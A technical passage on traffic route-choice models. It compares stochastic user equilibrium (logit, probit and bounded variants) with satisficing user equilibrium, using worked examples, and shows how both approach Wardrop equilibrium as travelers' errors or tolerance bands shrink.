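Assuming that route errors are independent is wrong here because anyone who underestimates the shared road underestimates both routes that use it. Daganzo and Sheffi therefore preferred the probit model, which puts normally distributed errors on links instead of routes. The error on a route is the sum of the errors on its links, so routes that share a link share its error. If errors on separate links are independent, with variance proportional to travel time, the probit model assigns 45 percent of travelers to route 1 and 27.5 percent to each side of the park. As the shared road grows toward the whole trip, the fraction of travelers on route 1 approaches one half.

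Probit also handles long trips better. Logit shares depend only on the difference in cost, so a 10-minute route attracts the same share against a 15-minute route as a 60-minute route does against a 65-minute one. Drivers are surely more likely to misjudge a 5-minute difference on the longer trip. If the variance of the error is 1 for each minute of travel and the routes do not overlap, the probit model assigns 84 percent of drivers to the faster route in the short case and 67 percent in the long one.

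The probit model takes more computation. Its probabilities have no simple formula for more than two routes, so modelers usually estimate them by simulation. A computer draws a random error for every link, sends everyone along the route that then looks fastest, and averages the flows over many draws. Because this takes so much computation, researchers have tried to repair the logit model instead, and Li, Wang and Nie list several attempts. One of them, path-size logit, gives a route less weight if other routes use its links. The two routes that pass the park on either side share 18 of their 20 minutes. The shared minutes count half, so each of these routes has a weight of 0.55, and the share of route 1 is 1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55), or about 48 percent.

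### What the error stands for

Daganzo and Sheffi assume that drivers misperceive travel times, but the same formulas also fit drivers who make no mistakes. Boyles and colleagues point out that eₖ can equally represent things other than travel time that drivers care about, such as comfort or scenery. A driver who knows that route 2 is 3 minutes slower may still think it the best route because she likes the view or hates the traffic lights on route 1.

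The error can also represent facts that the modeler does not have. A model usually gives a whole neighborhood one origin, though some residents live closer to route 1 and others to route 2, and they know which route is faster from home. This interpretation works only if the missing facts vary between drivers. If route 1 has potholes that everyone dislikes and the modeler never recorded, the modeler is uncertain about the cost, but drivers will still settle into a Wardrop equilibrium at costs that include the potholes, instead of splitting 57 to 43.

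Misperception is the only one of these interpretations that involves bounded rationality. If tastes vary or data are missing, every driver may be perfectly informed and choose the best route, and the apparent errors arise because the model omits things that matter to them. Guarda and Qian (2022), in *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data*, use traffic counts, speeds, incidents and census data to infer which attributes of a route matter to drivers besides its travel time, and apply the method to Fresno, California. When a model adds an attribute that matters to drivers, the remaining error shrinks even though the drivers are no better informed. An estimate of θ therefore depends on the modeler's data as well as on the drivers.

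The interpretation also matters for policy. With θ = 0.2 and two uncongested roads that take 20 and 30 minutes, 12 percent of drivers take the slower road and the average trip takes 21.2 minutes. If the city cuts the slower road's time to 28 minutes, more people use it and the average rises to 21.3. Traffic counts are the same whether those people misperceive the times or like the slower road for other reasons, but the effect on their welfare differs. If they misperceive the times, the improvement makes drivers worse off on average. If they like the road for other reasons, drivers are better off, because the average travel time, adjusted for those preferences, falls from 19.4 to 19.1 minutes.

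Where drivers do misperceive travel times, the model limits their knowledge but still assumes that each driver estimates the time on every available route, however many there are, and always picks the lowest. It also assumes that errors are unbiased, so drivers' estimates for each road are correct on average. Lasting errors are more plausible on some trips than on others. Li, Chen and Jin think that Wardrop equilibrium suits travel within cities, where commuters learn the times by experience, and see more need for the stochastic model on roads between cities, which drivers know less well.

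### Quantal response and costly attention

Stochastic user equilibrium is closely related to quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced to game theory in 1995. In their model, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities determined by random errors in their payoffs. Players judge each action by its expected payoff when everyone else chooses this way too. Li, Wang and Nie consider the logit form of stochastic user equilibrium conceptually very similar. With a continuum of travelers and the same θ, the two equilibria coincide, because the flows are then certain and the expected cost of a route equals its actual cost. However, McKelvey and Palfrey's players must correctly anticipate how often others err, while a driver can respond to travel times without thinking about other drivers.

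McKelvey and Palfrey built on Robert Rosenthal's 1989 proposal that players should use equally good strategies equally often, and better ones at least as often as worse ones. This rules out the Wardrop split in the example. If both routes took 20 minutes, Rosenthal's players would divide evenly, and the routes would no longer take 20 minutes. Route 1 must be at least slightly faster to keep twice as many people as route 2. This is why x₁ in the logit model approaches 10 as θ grows but never reaches it.

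Another line of work asks why people would choose by the logit formula in the first place. Eric van Damme suggested in 1987 that players can avoid mistakes by making a mental effort, which has a "control cost", and that they weigh this cost against the benefit of choosing well. Suppose a traveler picks her probabilities Pₖ to minimize

Σₖ Pₖcₖ + (1/θ) Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ.

The first sum is her average travel time and the second is the effort of controlling her choice, which is lowest when she chooses at random and highest when she always takes the same route. The calculation that solves Fisk's program gives the logit formula here too. On this account, θ is larger when choosing precisely takes less effort.

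Rational inattention, an idea of the economist Christopher Sims, puts the cost on information instead. A traveler does not know today's travel times and can learn about them as precisely as she likes, but more precise information costs more. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, the best strategy produces the probabilities

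Pₖ = wₖ exp(−θcₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−θcⱼ),

where wₖ is how often she takes route k on average over all the conditions that she might face. If the routes look alike in advance, the weights are equal and the formula is ordinary logit. Otherwise it can avoid two of the logit model's oddities. A route that is hardly ever worth considering can have a weight of zero and stay empty, and the two sides of the park share the weight that route 2 had before the fork.

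Rational inattention does not fit well with an equilibrium in which conditions are the same every day. It assumes that travelers make mistakes because travel times vary and keeping track of them takes effort. If a traveler knows from the start that route 1 always takes 18.57 minutes and route 2 always takes 21.43, she has nothing to keep track of and takes route 1 every time. If everyone reasons like this, the only steady outcome is Wardrop equilibrium. Van Damme's control costs avoid this problem because a player can know the payoffs and still choose the wrong route by mistake. But they explain errors by imprecise action rather than ignorance of travel times, which may describe a driver who misses her exit better than one who is wrong about which road is faster.

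## How the two kinds of equilibrium differ and where they overlap

A satisficing driver may know that another route is faster and still keep to her current one. A driver in a stochastic user equilibrium always takes the route she thinks is fastest, but she may be wrong about which one that is. Takalloo and Kwon point to this difference and a second one. The stochastic model gives the probability that a traveler takes each route, while the satisficing model determines which routes are acceptable but not how many people take each.

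| | Satisficing user equilibrium | Stochastic user equilibrium (logit) |
|---|---|---|
| A traveler takes | any route within ε of the fastest | the route that seems fastest |
| Split of 15 travelers over two routes | any x₁ from 9 to 11 if ε = 2 | x₁ = 9.70 if θ = 1 |
| Routes slightly slower than the fastest | may be empty | carry traffic |
| Very slow routes | are empty | carry a little traffic |

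In the logit example, each traveler takes route 1 with 65 percent probability, and because the model treats traffic as a fluid, exactly 65 percent of the traffic uses that route. The satisficing range from 9 to 11 has no probabilities, so a planner has no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends.

The models also treat unused routes differently. Di calls a route zero-acceptable if its cost is within the band but nobody takes it. The logit model has no such routes.

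### Stochastic equilibria inside an indifference band

Despite these differences, every stochastic user equilibrium on finitely many routes is also a satisficing equilibrium if the band ε is at least as large as the difference in travel time between the slowest and fastest used routes. In the two-route example with θ = 1, the routes take 19.70 and 20.30 minutes, so any ε of at least 0.6 minutes is enough. With θ = 0.1, the difference is 2.9 minutes.

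This overlap means little when errors are unbounded, because the slowest route on the map then determines how wide the band must be. Including the 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ travelers on a one-hour detour requires a band more than 40 minutes wide, which permits every possible split between the two main routes.

Bounded errors give a more useful result. Suppose that all errors lie within an interval w minutes wide. A traveler takes route k only if cₖ + eₖ ≤ cⱼ + eⱼ for every other route j, and therefore only if

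cₖ − cⱼ ≤ eⱼ − eₖ ≤ w.

Every used route is then within w of the fastest, so the flow is a satisficing equilibrium with ε = w, no matter how the errors are distributed within the interval.

Conversely, the logit model can reproduce only some of the satisficing equilibria. As θ rises from zero, x₁ in the logit equilibrium rises from 7.5 toward 10. No θ produces the satisficing equilibria between 10 and 11, where most people take route 1 although it is slower. Other error distributions can produce them, but if the errors average zero, some may have to be much larger than the 2-minute satisficing band. When x₁ = 11, route 1 takes 21 minutes and route 2 takes 19. Eleven travelers must overestimate route 2 relative to route 1 by at least 2 minutes, so the other four must err in the opposite direction by at least 5.5 minutes on average.

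### Satisficing as a shared mistake

Takalloo and Kwon dispense with the requirement that errors average zero. In their model, travelers perceive the time on link a as λₐtₐ, where the factor λₐ lies between 1/(1 + κ) and 1. They may underestimate a link but never overestimate it. The factors can differ between links and between origin-destination pairs, but all travelers of the same pair share them, and everyone takes a route with the lowest perceived time. The lemma states that the resulting flow is a satisficing equilibrium with multiplicative tolerance κ. For any used route k and any other route j,

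cₖ/(1 + κ) ≤ perceived cost of k ≤ perceived cost of j ≤ cⱼ.

The first inequality holds because no factor is below 1/(1 + κ), the second because people use route k, and the third because no factor exceeds 1. Multiplying through by 1 + κ gives the satisficing condition.

Suppose κ = 0.1 and everyone perceives route 2's time correctly but thinks route 1 takes 1/1.1 of its true time. Then 10.95 travelers take route 1, the upper end of the satisficing range. The routes take 20.95 and 19.05 minutes, but travelers think both take 19.05. Shared errors also explain the bad equilibrium on the ring of five towns. If the travelers from each town perceive the links of their long way at two thirds of the true cost, a trip that costs 9 seems to cost 6, the same as the short way.

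Takalloo and Kwon don't prove a converse, and they warn that the two notions are not equivalent in general. With errors on links, the converse is false. A counterexample is the network made of two copies of the example joined end to end, with 10 travelers taking A then C, one taking A then D, and four taking B then D. Link A takes 21 minutes, B takes 19, and C and D take 20 each. The slowest used routes take 41 minutes and the fastest takes 39, so a tolerance of just over 5 percent is enough. But some travelers reach D by A and others by B, so if they all minimize the same perceived time, A and B must seem equally fast, which requires a κ of at least 10.5 percent.

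Errors on whole routes remove this obstacle. Kleer and Schäfer (2017) prove in *Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games* that for identical travelers with one origin and one destination, such errors generate exactly the satisficing equilibria. To show that any given satisficing equilibrium can arise this way, they let travelers overestimate the time on each used route just enough to make it seem as slow as the slowest used one. No overestimate has to exceed the fraction κ, because the slowest used route takes at most 1 + κ times as long as any other route. Travelers overestimate the unused routes by the full κ, so none of these seems faster. For the additive band, the surcharges of up to ε in Di's complementarity problem serve the same purpose as these overestimates, with any number of origin-destination pairs. They can represent time that travelers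 wrongly expect to spend on a route.

The equivalence depends on whether all travelers misperceive the same routes. Suppose that three uncongested routes take 20, 22 and 24 minutes, and that half of the travelers tolerate 10 percent of extra time and the other half 20 percent. The first half may all take the 22-minute route and the second half the 24-minute one, for an average of 23 minutes. Now suppose that, instead of tolerating extra time, both halves overestimate the times of the same routes, the first half by up to 10 percent and the second half by twice as much. The first half will take the 22-minute route only if they overestimate the 20-minute route by the full 10 percent and perceive the 22-minute route correctly. The second half then also perceive the 22-minute route correctly, so they take it rather than the 24-minute one, and the average is 22 minutes.

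Kleer and Schäfer show that these losses, 15 and 10 percent above Wardrop equilibrium, are the largest possible for two such groups with one origin and one destination on any series-parallel network (one built by joining links end to end or side by side). They conclude that misperception does less harm than satisficing in the worst case. This holds only if the groups misjudge the same routes in the same direction. If each group made its own errors, one could treat the groups as separate origin-destination pairs, and the difference would disappear.

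Travelers in all these models choose the route that seems fastest based on inaccurate travel times, as they do in stochastic user equilibrium. But in these models the errors are fixed and bounded, and everyone in a group shares them, so all the routes a group uses seem equally fast to its members. The result is a Wardrop equilibrium in perceived times. In stochastic user equilibrium, errors vary from person to person and average zero, and people on different routes usually disagree about which is faster. Takalloo and Kwon's lemma therefore doesn't cover the standard logit and probit models, whose errors are also unbounded.

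### Bounding the errors or the routes

Several hybrid models keep random errors but let very slow routes stay empty. *Stochastic User Equilibrium with Equilibrated Choice Sets* (Watling, Rasmussen and Nielsen, 2015) proposed a model in which travelers misperceive travel times, as in stochastic user equilibrium, but some routes can go unused, as in Wardrop equilibrium. The set of used routes must be consistent with the travel times it produces.

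Simply cutting off the logit model at a threshold can leave it without an equilibrium, because a route's share jumps at the threshold. This happens in the two-route example if the 22-minute detour is added, θ stays at 1, and travelers consider only routes within 2.5 minutes of the fastest. If nobody considers the detour, route 1 takes 19.70 minutes, so the detour is 2.30 minutes slower and travelers should consider it. Once they do, some traffic leaves route 1, its time falls to 19.35 minutes, and the detour is 2.65 minutes slower, so travelers should exclude it.

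The bounded choice model of Watling, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic user equilibrium with a bounded choice model*, removes the jump. If m is the cost of the fastest route and ρ the bound, the share of route k is proportional to

exp(θ(m + ρ − cₖ)) − 1,

or zero if this is negative. The share falls smoothly to zero as the route's cost approaches m + ρ. In the example with θ = 1 and ρ = 2.5, about 9.65 travelers take route 1, 5.20 take route 2 and 0.14 take the detour, compared with 0.66 on the detour in the ordinary logit model. A one-hour detour would carry nobody at all.

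Every equilibrium of this model is a satisficing equilibrium with ε = ρ. It also satisfies the stricter rule of Sun and colleagues that every route below the threshold must carry some traffic. Watling and his coauthors give conditions under which the equilibrium is unique, and the model then gives a single forecast within the satisficing range.

Kitthamkesorn and Chen (2024), in *Stochastic User Equilibrium Model with a Bounded Perceived Travel Time*, bound the perceived times themselves. For each origin-destination pair, these lie in a window from l to u. The share of route k is proportional to (u − cₖ)/(cₖ − l), or zero if cₖ is u or more. The modeler chooses the width of the window, b = u − l, and its position adjusts to traffic. The equilibrium minimizes

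B(x) − b Σₖ ln(fₖ + 1),

where B is again the Beckmann potential. Unlike the entropy term in Fisk's program, the logarithm here has a finite slope at zero flow, so a slow enough route stays empty. The function is still strictly convex, which makes the route flows unique. With b = 2 in the three-route example, the window runs from 19.74 to 21.74 minutes and nobody takes the 22-minute detour.

This program is flawed because its forecast depends on the unit in which the modeler counts traffic. The 1 in the logarithm is one such unit. With b = 2, the two main routes differ by 0.15 minutes. If each of the 15 travelers represents 100 cars and the modeler counts cars instead, the difference shrinks to 0.002 minutes, although neither the road nor the drivers have changed.

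The choice of hybrid model matters as much as the width of the bound. Kitthamkesorn and Chen compared their model with the bounded choice model on a test network, with a bound of 10 in both. For one origin-destination pair with light traffic, the bounded choice model spread travelers over seven routes, with 32 percent on the most popular. Their model spread them over four routes, with 88 percent on that same route. Both forecasts are satisficing equilibria for a bound of 10.

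A bound on total cost also allows some routes that few people would choose. On a 40-minute trip, a detour off the highway that takes 6 minutes instead of 2 adds only 10 percent to the total. A newer version of the bounded choice model therefore also excludes any route with a segment that takes too much longer than the fastest way between the same two points. *A Link-Based Algorithm for Stochastic User Equilibrium with Bounded Choice* (Nagae, 2026) compares the models on the Sioux Falls network. The logit model used 1,632,820 routes. Limiting total cost to 1.6 times the minimum reduced that to 5,153, and also limiting each segment to 1.8 times its minimum reduced it to 3,426.

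Nobody has proved that the version with segment limits has a unique equilibrium. The limits also don't always keep the number of routes small. On a large model of the Chicago region, Nagae found an average of more than 1,000 routes per origin-destination pair even when both limits allowed only 2 percent extra cost.

### Can flows reveal the kind of traveler?

A planner cannot tell from flows and travel times alone whether travelers are satisficing or misperceiving route times. Suppose the planner counts 9.70 travelers on route 1 and 5.30 on route 2, and measures times of 19.70 and 20.30 minutes. The travelers could be logit choosers with θ = 1, satisficers with a tolerance of at least 0.6 minutes, or optimizers who all overestimate the time on route 1 by 0.6 minutes. More precise counts would not help, because every satisficing equilibrium is also an equilibrium of optimizers who share some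 set of errors about route times.

Data can still rule out particular versions of each model. If 11 travelers take route 1 when it is 2 minutes slower, the logit model is wrong for every θ, and so is any satisficing model with a band narrower than 2 minutes. An empty route also contradicts the logit model in principle, but it is weaker evidence because no traffic counter can distinguish zero from 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ travelers.

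Watching how traffic responds to a change gives more information. If roadworks cut the time on route 2 by half a minute, the logit model with θ = 1 predicts that x₁ will fall from 9.70 to 9.48, while satisficers with a 2-minute band need not move. Unchanged flows would therefore count against the logit model with that θ, but the predicted shift would not rule out satisficing, because both splits are within the band before and after the change.

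Di and Liu (2016), in *Boundedly rational route choice behavior*, note that the parameters of bounded rationality are usually latent and hard to estimate. To distinguish satisficing from misperception, a researcher needs to know what individual drivers believe about travel times as well as which routes they take. A driver on the slower route who thinks it is faster is misperceiving travel times. If she knows it is slower, she may be satisficing, or she may prefer the route for another reason, such as its scenery.

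## What happens to each equilibrium as its bound on rationality is removed

Setting ε = 0 in the definition of satisficing user equilibrium gives exactly Wardrop's condition, because a driver with no tolerance for delay accepts only the fastest route. Similarly, Sheffi (1985), in *Urban Transportation Networks*, notes that the conditions for stochastic user equilibrium reduce to Wardrop's when the variance of perceived travel times is zero, meaning that drivers make no errors. But neither fact shows that almost perfectly rational drivers produce almost the same traffic, which requires the equilibria to approach Wardrop equilibrium as ε shrinks or θ grows. These limits compare populations with different tolerances or errors, and don't show whether any one population moves toward them.

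### Shrinking the indifference band

If the bands ε of a sequence of satisficing equilibria shrink to zero and their route flows converge to a pattern f, then f is a Wardrop equilibrium. Any route k used in f is also used in every pattern far enough along the sequence, so in each of those patterns cₖ ≤ cⱼ + ε for every other route j of the same origin-destination pair. Because costs are continuous, cₖ(f) ≤ cⱼ(f) in the limit. Satisficing equilibria with narrow bands must therefore lie close to the set of Wardrop equilibria. Otherwise, some would stay at least a fixed distance from that set as the band shrank, and because the set of feasible flows is closed and bounded, a sequence of them would converge to a pattern that is not a Wardrop equilibrium, which contradicts the first result.

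How close they lie depends on how steeply costs rise with traffic. Takalloo and Kwon use a standard condition called strong monotonicity. Link costs are strongly monotone with modulus α > 0 if, for any two patterns of link flows x and y,

Σₐ (tₐ(x) − tₐ(y))(xₐ − yₐ) ≥ α Σₐ (xₐ − yₐ)².

When each link's cost depends only on its own flow, it is enough that every additional traveler on a link adds at least α to its cost.

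Let f be a satisficing equilibrium with link flows x, let f⁰ be a Wardrop equilibrium with link flows x⁰, and let Q be the total number of travelers. Freeze all costs at their values under f. Nobody pays more than ε above the lowest cost for their trip, so rearranging everyone into the pattern f⁰ can lower the total bill by at most εQ:

Σₖ cₖ(f)(fₖ − f⁰ₖ) ≤ εQ.

Now freeze costs at their values under f⁰ instead. By the variational inequality, no rearrangement can lower the bill:

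Σₖ cₖ(f⁰)(fₖ − f⁰ₖ) ≥ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first, and writing route costs as sums of link costs, gives

Σₐ (tₐ(x) − tₐ(x⁰))(xₐ − x⁰ₐ) ≤ εQ.

By strong monotonicity, the left side is at least α times the squared distance between the two patterns of link flows. Hence

Σₐ (xₐ − x⁰ₐ)² ≤ εQ/α.

In the two-route example, α = 1 and Q = 15, so a 2-minute band bounds the squared distance between f and f⁰ by 30. The true maximum is 2, reached when one route has one traveler too many and the other has one too few. The bound is loose because it assumes that all 15 travelers could save 2 minutes. If only m of them have to change routes to turn f into f⁰, they can save at most εm minutes in total, so εm can replace εQ. When x₁ differs from 10 by m, the squared distance is 2m², and 2m² ≤ εm gives m ≤ ε/2. This is the range found earlier, which runs from 9 to 11 when ε = 2.

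There is no such bound if travel times don't rise with traffic. Suppose two roads take 20 and 20.1 minutes regardless of traffic. With a band ε of at least 0.1 minutes, everyone may take the slower road, while in Wardrop equilibrium everyone takes the faster one. As ε shrinks, the worst equilibrium stays the same until ε falls below 0.1, then jumps to Wardrop's.

The Bureau of Public Roads function is a borderline case. Its slope is zero on an empty road, so it is not strongly monotone. However, the difference between two fourth powers is at least the fourth power of the difference, so the same proof gives

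Σₐ bₐ |xₐ − x⁰ₐ|⁵ ≤ εQ,

where bₐ is the coefficient of the fourth power on link a. This still forces link flows to converge, although the guarantee improves slowly as ε falls.

*The Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* proves that the best and worst total travel times change continuously with the band, so both also approach the Wardrop total, 300 minutes in the example, as the band shrinks to zero. Some published bounds on the price of satisficing do not converge to the true ratio, which is 1 at zero tolerance. The looser bound, from work on approximate Nash equilibria, equals 4/3 there for linear travel time functions, because it compares satisficing with the lowest possible total travel time, which Wardrop equilibrium itself can exceed by a third.

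### Shrinking the errors

For the logit model, Fisk's program gives both the limit and a bound. Suppose that d travelers of an origin-destination pair choose among n routes. The entropy of their route flows,

H(f) = −Σₖ fₖ ln(fₖ/d),

is zero if they all take the same route, and reaches its maximum of d ln n if they spread evenly. With several pairs, H is the sum of their entropies. Fisk's program then amounts to minimizing B(x) − H(f)/θ, because dividing fₖ by d changes the function only by a constant.

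Let g be the logit equilibrium, with link flows y. Since g minimizes this function, its value is no higher than that of a Wardrop equilibrium f⁰:

B(y) − H(g)/θ ≤ B(x⁰) − H(f⁰)/θ.

H(f⁰) is at least zero, and H(g) is at most the sum of d ln n over all pairs. So

B(y) − B(x⁰) ≤ (1/θ) Σ d ln n.

The right side goes to zero as θ grows, so any limit of logit equilibria minimizes the Beckmann potential and is a Wardrop equilibrium. Adding routes loosens the bound slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of routes. An origin-destination pair with two routes contributes 0.7/θ per traveler, and a pair with 3,100 routes, about the average in the Sioux Falls network, contributes 8/θ.

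If costs are strongly monotone, B exceeds its minimum by at least α/2 times the squared distance in link flows. The squared distance is then at most 2/(αθ) times the sum of d ln n. The table compares both bounds with the actual distances in the two-route example.

| Limit on rationality | Bound on the distance of x₁ from 10 | Largest actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 3.87 | 1 |
| ε = 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
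| θ = 1 | 3.22 | 0.30 |
| θ = 100 | 0.32 | 0.0035 |

Making the band or the errors 100 times smaller makes each bound 10 times smaller, but it makes the actual distance about 100 times smaller. In the logit model, route 1 must be about (ln 2)/θ minutes faster to attract twice as many people as route 2. Each traveler who switches routes changes the difference in travel times by 2 minutes, so x₁ is about (ln 2)/(2θ) below 10.

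This proof needs a Beckmann potential, which generally doesn't exist when links affect each other asymmetrically. A second argument doesn't need one. *New Formulations of the Stochastic User Equilibrium with Logit Route Choice* treats the logit equilibrium as a Wardrop equilibrium in "perceived cost", which in the notation used here is cₖ + (ln fₖ)/θ. This perceived cost is the same on every route between the same origin and destination. As θ grows, (ln fₖ)/θ goes to zero on any route that keeps at least a fixed positive flow, so the costs of these routes become equal. A route can stay slower than the others only if its flow falls toward zero.

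The same limit holds for error distributions other than the logit model's. Suppose that route k takes δ minutes longer than route j. A traveler takes k only if the difference between her errors for the two routes is at least δ. If the errors average zero, the probability of this is at most the variance of that difference divided by δ², by Chebyshev's inequality. Slower routes therefore lose their traffic as the variance shrinks to zero. Watling and colleagues consider stochastic user equilibrium a generalization of Wardrop equilibrium because it can approximate Wardrop equilibrium to any accuracy.

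### Which route flows each limit selects

The two limits agree on link flows when these are unique, but not on route flows. If two copies of the example are joined end to end, with A and C carrying 10 travelers each and B and D carrying 5 each, Wardrop's condition allows any number from 5 to 10 to take A then C. All these patterns are satisficing equilibria for every ε, so they remain as the band shrinks to zero.

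In the limit, the logit model selects the Wardrop equilibrium with the highest entropy. In the inequality that compares g with f⁰, B(y) is at least B(x⁰) because x⁰ minimizes B, so H(g) ≥ H(f⁰). The logit equilibrium therefore has at least as much entropy as any Wardrop equilibrium at every θ. The same must hold in the limit, which is itself a Wardrop equilibrium. Only one Wardrop equilibrium can have the highest entropy because entropy is strictly concave.

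*A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that entropy measures how many ways individual travelers can be assigned to routes to produce a given pattern. The three patterns below, each for 15 travelers, all put the same traffic on any given link, but the number of possible assignments differs enormously between them.

| Travelers on A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D | Ways of assigning 15 people |
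|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 5 | 3,003 |
| 5, 5, 5, 0 | 756,756 |
| 7, 3, 3, 2 | 3,603,600 |

If travelers may be divided into fractions, entropy is highest at 6.67, 3.33, 3.33 and 1.67. Planners often impose this proportional split as a separate rule, and logit flows are proportional in this way at every θ. Moving one traveler from A–C to A–D and another from B–D to B–C leaves all link flows unchanged. Because logit flows are proportional to exp(−θcₖ) and route costs are sums of link costs, the flow on A–C times the flow on B–D equals the flow on A–D times the flow on B–C. Larger networks allow more complicated exchanges of this kind. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that, with strictly monotone link costs, a Wardrop equilibrium has maximum entropy if and only if the corresponding equation holds for every such exchange.

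Other error distributions select other Wardrop equilibria. A weighted logit model, in which flows are proportional to wₖ exp(−θcₖ), converges as θ grows to the Wardrop equilibrium that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weights, Σₖ fₖ ln(fₖ/(dwₖ)). If A–C has twice the weight of each other route, perhaps because it is signposted, the route flows approach 7.19, 2.81, 2.81 and 2.19. The link flows are the same as before.

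If errors are correlated, the limit can even be one of the extremes. Suppose that A and C are motorways, and that anyone who overestimates A relative to B overestimates C relative to D by the same amount. Then everyone who takes A also takes C, and the flows approach 10, 0, 0 and 5 as the errors shrink. If drivers who overestimate A instead underestimate C by the same amount, and the errors are distributed symmetrically, the flows approach 5, 5, 5 and 0. If the link errors are independent, as in the simplest probit model, the two choices are independent, and the limit is again the maximum-entropy pattern.

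A planner who uses the logit limit to find route flows therefore makes an assumption about errors too small to affect link flows, so traffic counts on links can't confirm it.

### How close computed flows come to the limit

Li, Chen and Jin computed logit equilibria on standard test networks and compared their link flows with Wardrop flows from a separate algorithm. For each network they created 200 scenarios by randomly changing demand, road capacities and free-flow travel times. The same θ implies very different behavior on networks with different costs, so they set the sharpness of choice using θ times the average cost of a trip on empty roads. At a product of 1, the standard deviation of the errors is 128 percent of that average cost, and at 100 it is 1.3 percent.

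On the Sioux Falls network, the average percentage difference from Wardrop link flows fell from 28.6 percent at a setting of 1 to 0.33 percent at 100. On the Eastern Massachusetts network, it fell from 86 percent at 10 to 11.2 percent at 100, the highest setting. The model, which permits circular routes, has no equilibrium on this second network at settings of 3 and below.

The 11.2 percent average overstates the gap between the logit and Wardrop flows because it gives a quiet street as much weight as a highway, and a few mistaken drivers can double the flow on a quiet street. The median was 4.7 percent, and the logit flows accounted for 99.8 percent of the variance in Wardrop flows across links.

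A faster version of their program permits only links that lead closer to the destination, measured on empty roads. On Sioux Falls, its flows still differ from Wardrop's by 24.1 percent at a setting of 100. Even without errors, drivers cannot use the routes that the model excludes, so the flows approach a Wardrop equilibrium among the permitted routes only. With this version, the differences on the Barcelona and Winnipeg networks are 65.0 and 73.7 percent. The cost function contributes to these two differences because it stops rising once flow reaches 100 times the nominal capacity, and many links in these scenarios exceed that level. Where costs don't respond to flow, α is zero and the bounds on distance no longer apply.

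### Finitely many travelers

These proofs treat traffic as a fluid. In 1998, Martin Hazelton proposed conditional stochastic user equilibrium, a model for a finite number of travelers. Each traveler chooses a route by the logit formula, using the route costs that result from everyone else's choices before she joins a route. The result is a probability distribution over the possible assignments of travelers to routes, whereas ordinary stochastic user equilibrium is a single flow pattern.

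Qiao and Sun (2026), in *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution*, show that if all travelers have the same θ and link costs are separable, the probability of an assignment is proportional to exp(−θΦ), where

Φ(x) = Σₐ [tₐ(0) + tₐ(1) + … + tₐ(xₐ − 1)].

Φ is a discrete counterpart of the Beckmann potential, with a sum in place of the area under each cost curve. Adding a traveler to a route raises Φ by the cost she takes into account, so the logit formula makes assignments with a low Φ more likely.

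In the two-route example with 15 travelers, Φ = (x₁ − 10)² + 230. With θ = 1, route 1 has 10 travelers with a probability of 55 percent, 9 with 34 percent, and 11 with 9 percent. The average is 9.71, close to the fluid model's 9.70. Qiao and Sun found similar agreement on a small network with 60 travelers, where average link flows were within 0.1 percent of the logit equilibrium.

The distribution also describes how much flows vary. Someone who joins a route makes it less attractive to others, so congestion dampens fluctuations. When Qiao and Sun calculated flows on the Sioux Falls network with θ = 0.3, the total variance of link flows was 28 percent of what it would be if travelers chose independently at fixed costs. Raising θ from 0.05 to 1 reduced the variance by a factor of 7.7.

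As θ grows without limit, however, the distribution becomes uniform over the assignments that minimize Φ, which need not be Wardrop equilibria. With 15 travelers, these assignments put 10 people on route 1, which matches the Wardrop equilibrium. With 16 travelers, the Wardrop equilibrium is 10.5 and 5.5, but Φ is lowest when either 10 or 11 people take route 1. Either way, one route takes 20 minutes and the other 21.

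The flows keep moving between these two splits even when noise vanishes. With 10 people on route 1 and 6 on route 2, a traveler on route 2 who doesn't count herself sees 20 minutes on both routes and may choose either. If she moves, each of the 11 people now on route 1 sees the same tie. Ten people can be chosen from 16 in 8,008 ways and eleven in 4,368, so the split with 10 on route 1 occurs 65 percent of the time. On average, 10.35 people take route 1, so even the average differs from the Wardrop flow.

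The order of the limits therefore matters. Qiao and Sun let the number of travelers grow first, with each representing a smaller part of the same total demand. For continuous, nondecreasing costs, the distribution then concentrates on the logit equilibrium that solves Fisk's program, and letting θ grow afterwards leads to Wardrop equilibrium. If θ grows first, a finite population ends at the minimizers of Φ, which can still differ from the Wardrop proportions. A larger population can then close this gap. For example, 1,600 travelers who together cause as much congestion as the original 16 can split in exactly the Wardrop proportions. The gap hardly matters on a highway with thousands of cars, but it can matter for an origin-destination pair with only a few travelers.

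### Raising the costs instead of removing the errors

Flows can also approach Wardrop equilibrium while drivers' errors stay the same size, if all costs grow in proportion. The logit formula depends on θ and the costs only through their product, θcₖ, so multiplying all costs by λ has the same effect on flows as multiplying θ by λ. Under satisficing, multiplying all costs by λ likewise has the same effect on the permitted flows as dividing the band ε by λ.

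Suppose all travel times in the two-route example are multiplied by λ = 10, while θ stays at 0.1 and the standard deviation of the errors stays at 12.8 minutes. The number of people on route 1 rises from 8.57 to 9.70, the same as with the original times and θ = 1. But people who mistakenly choose the slower route still lose time, and the difference between the two routes grows from 2.9 to 6 minutes. It approaches 6.9 minutes as λ increases further, so it becomes small only relative to the length of the trip.

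Adding the same 30 minutes to every route would not bring flows closer to Wardrop equilibrium, since the logit model and the additive band depend only on differences in travel time between routes.

Sheffi uses a similar argument to explain why Wardrop equilibrium is a good approximation on highly congested networks. In his example, two roads each have a capacity of 1, and travel times rise ever more steeply as flows approach capacity. If both roads are nearly full, even a small shift of traffic makes one road slower by enough that drivers notice despite their errors. For any fixed error variance, the Wardrop and stochastic equilibria practically coincide at some level of demand. Sheffi recommends Wardrop equilibrium for uniformly congested networks and the stochastic model for intermediate congestion. On nearly empty roads, where flow hardly affects travel times, he considers it enough to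 apply the choice probabilities without computing an equilibrium.

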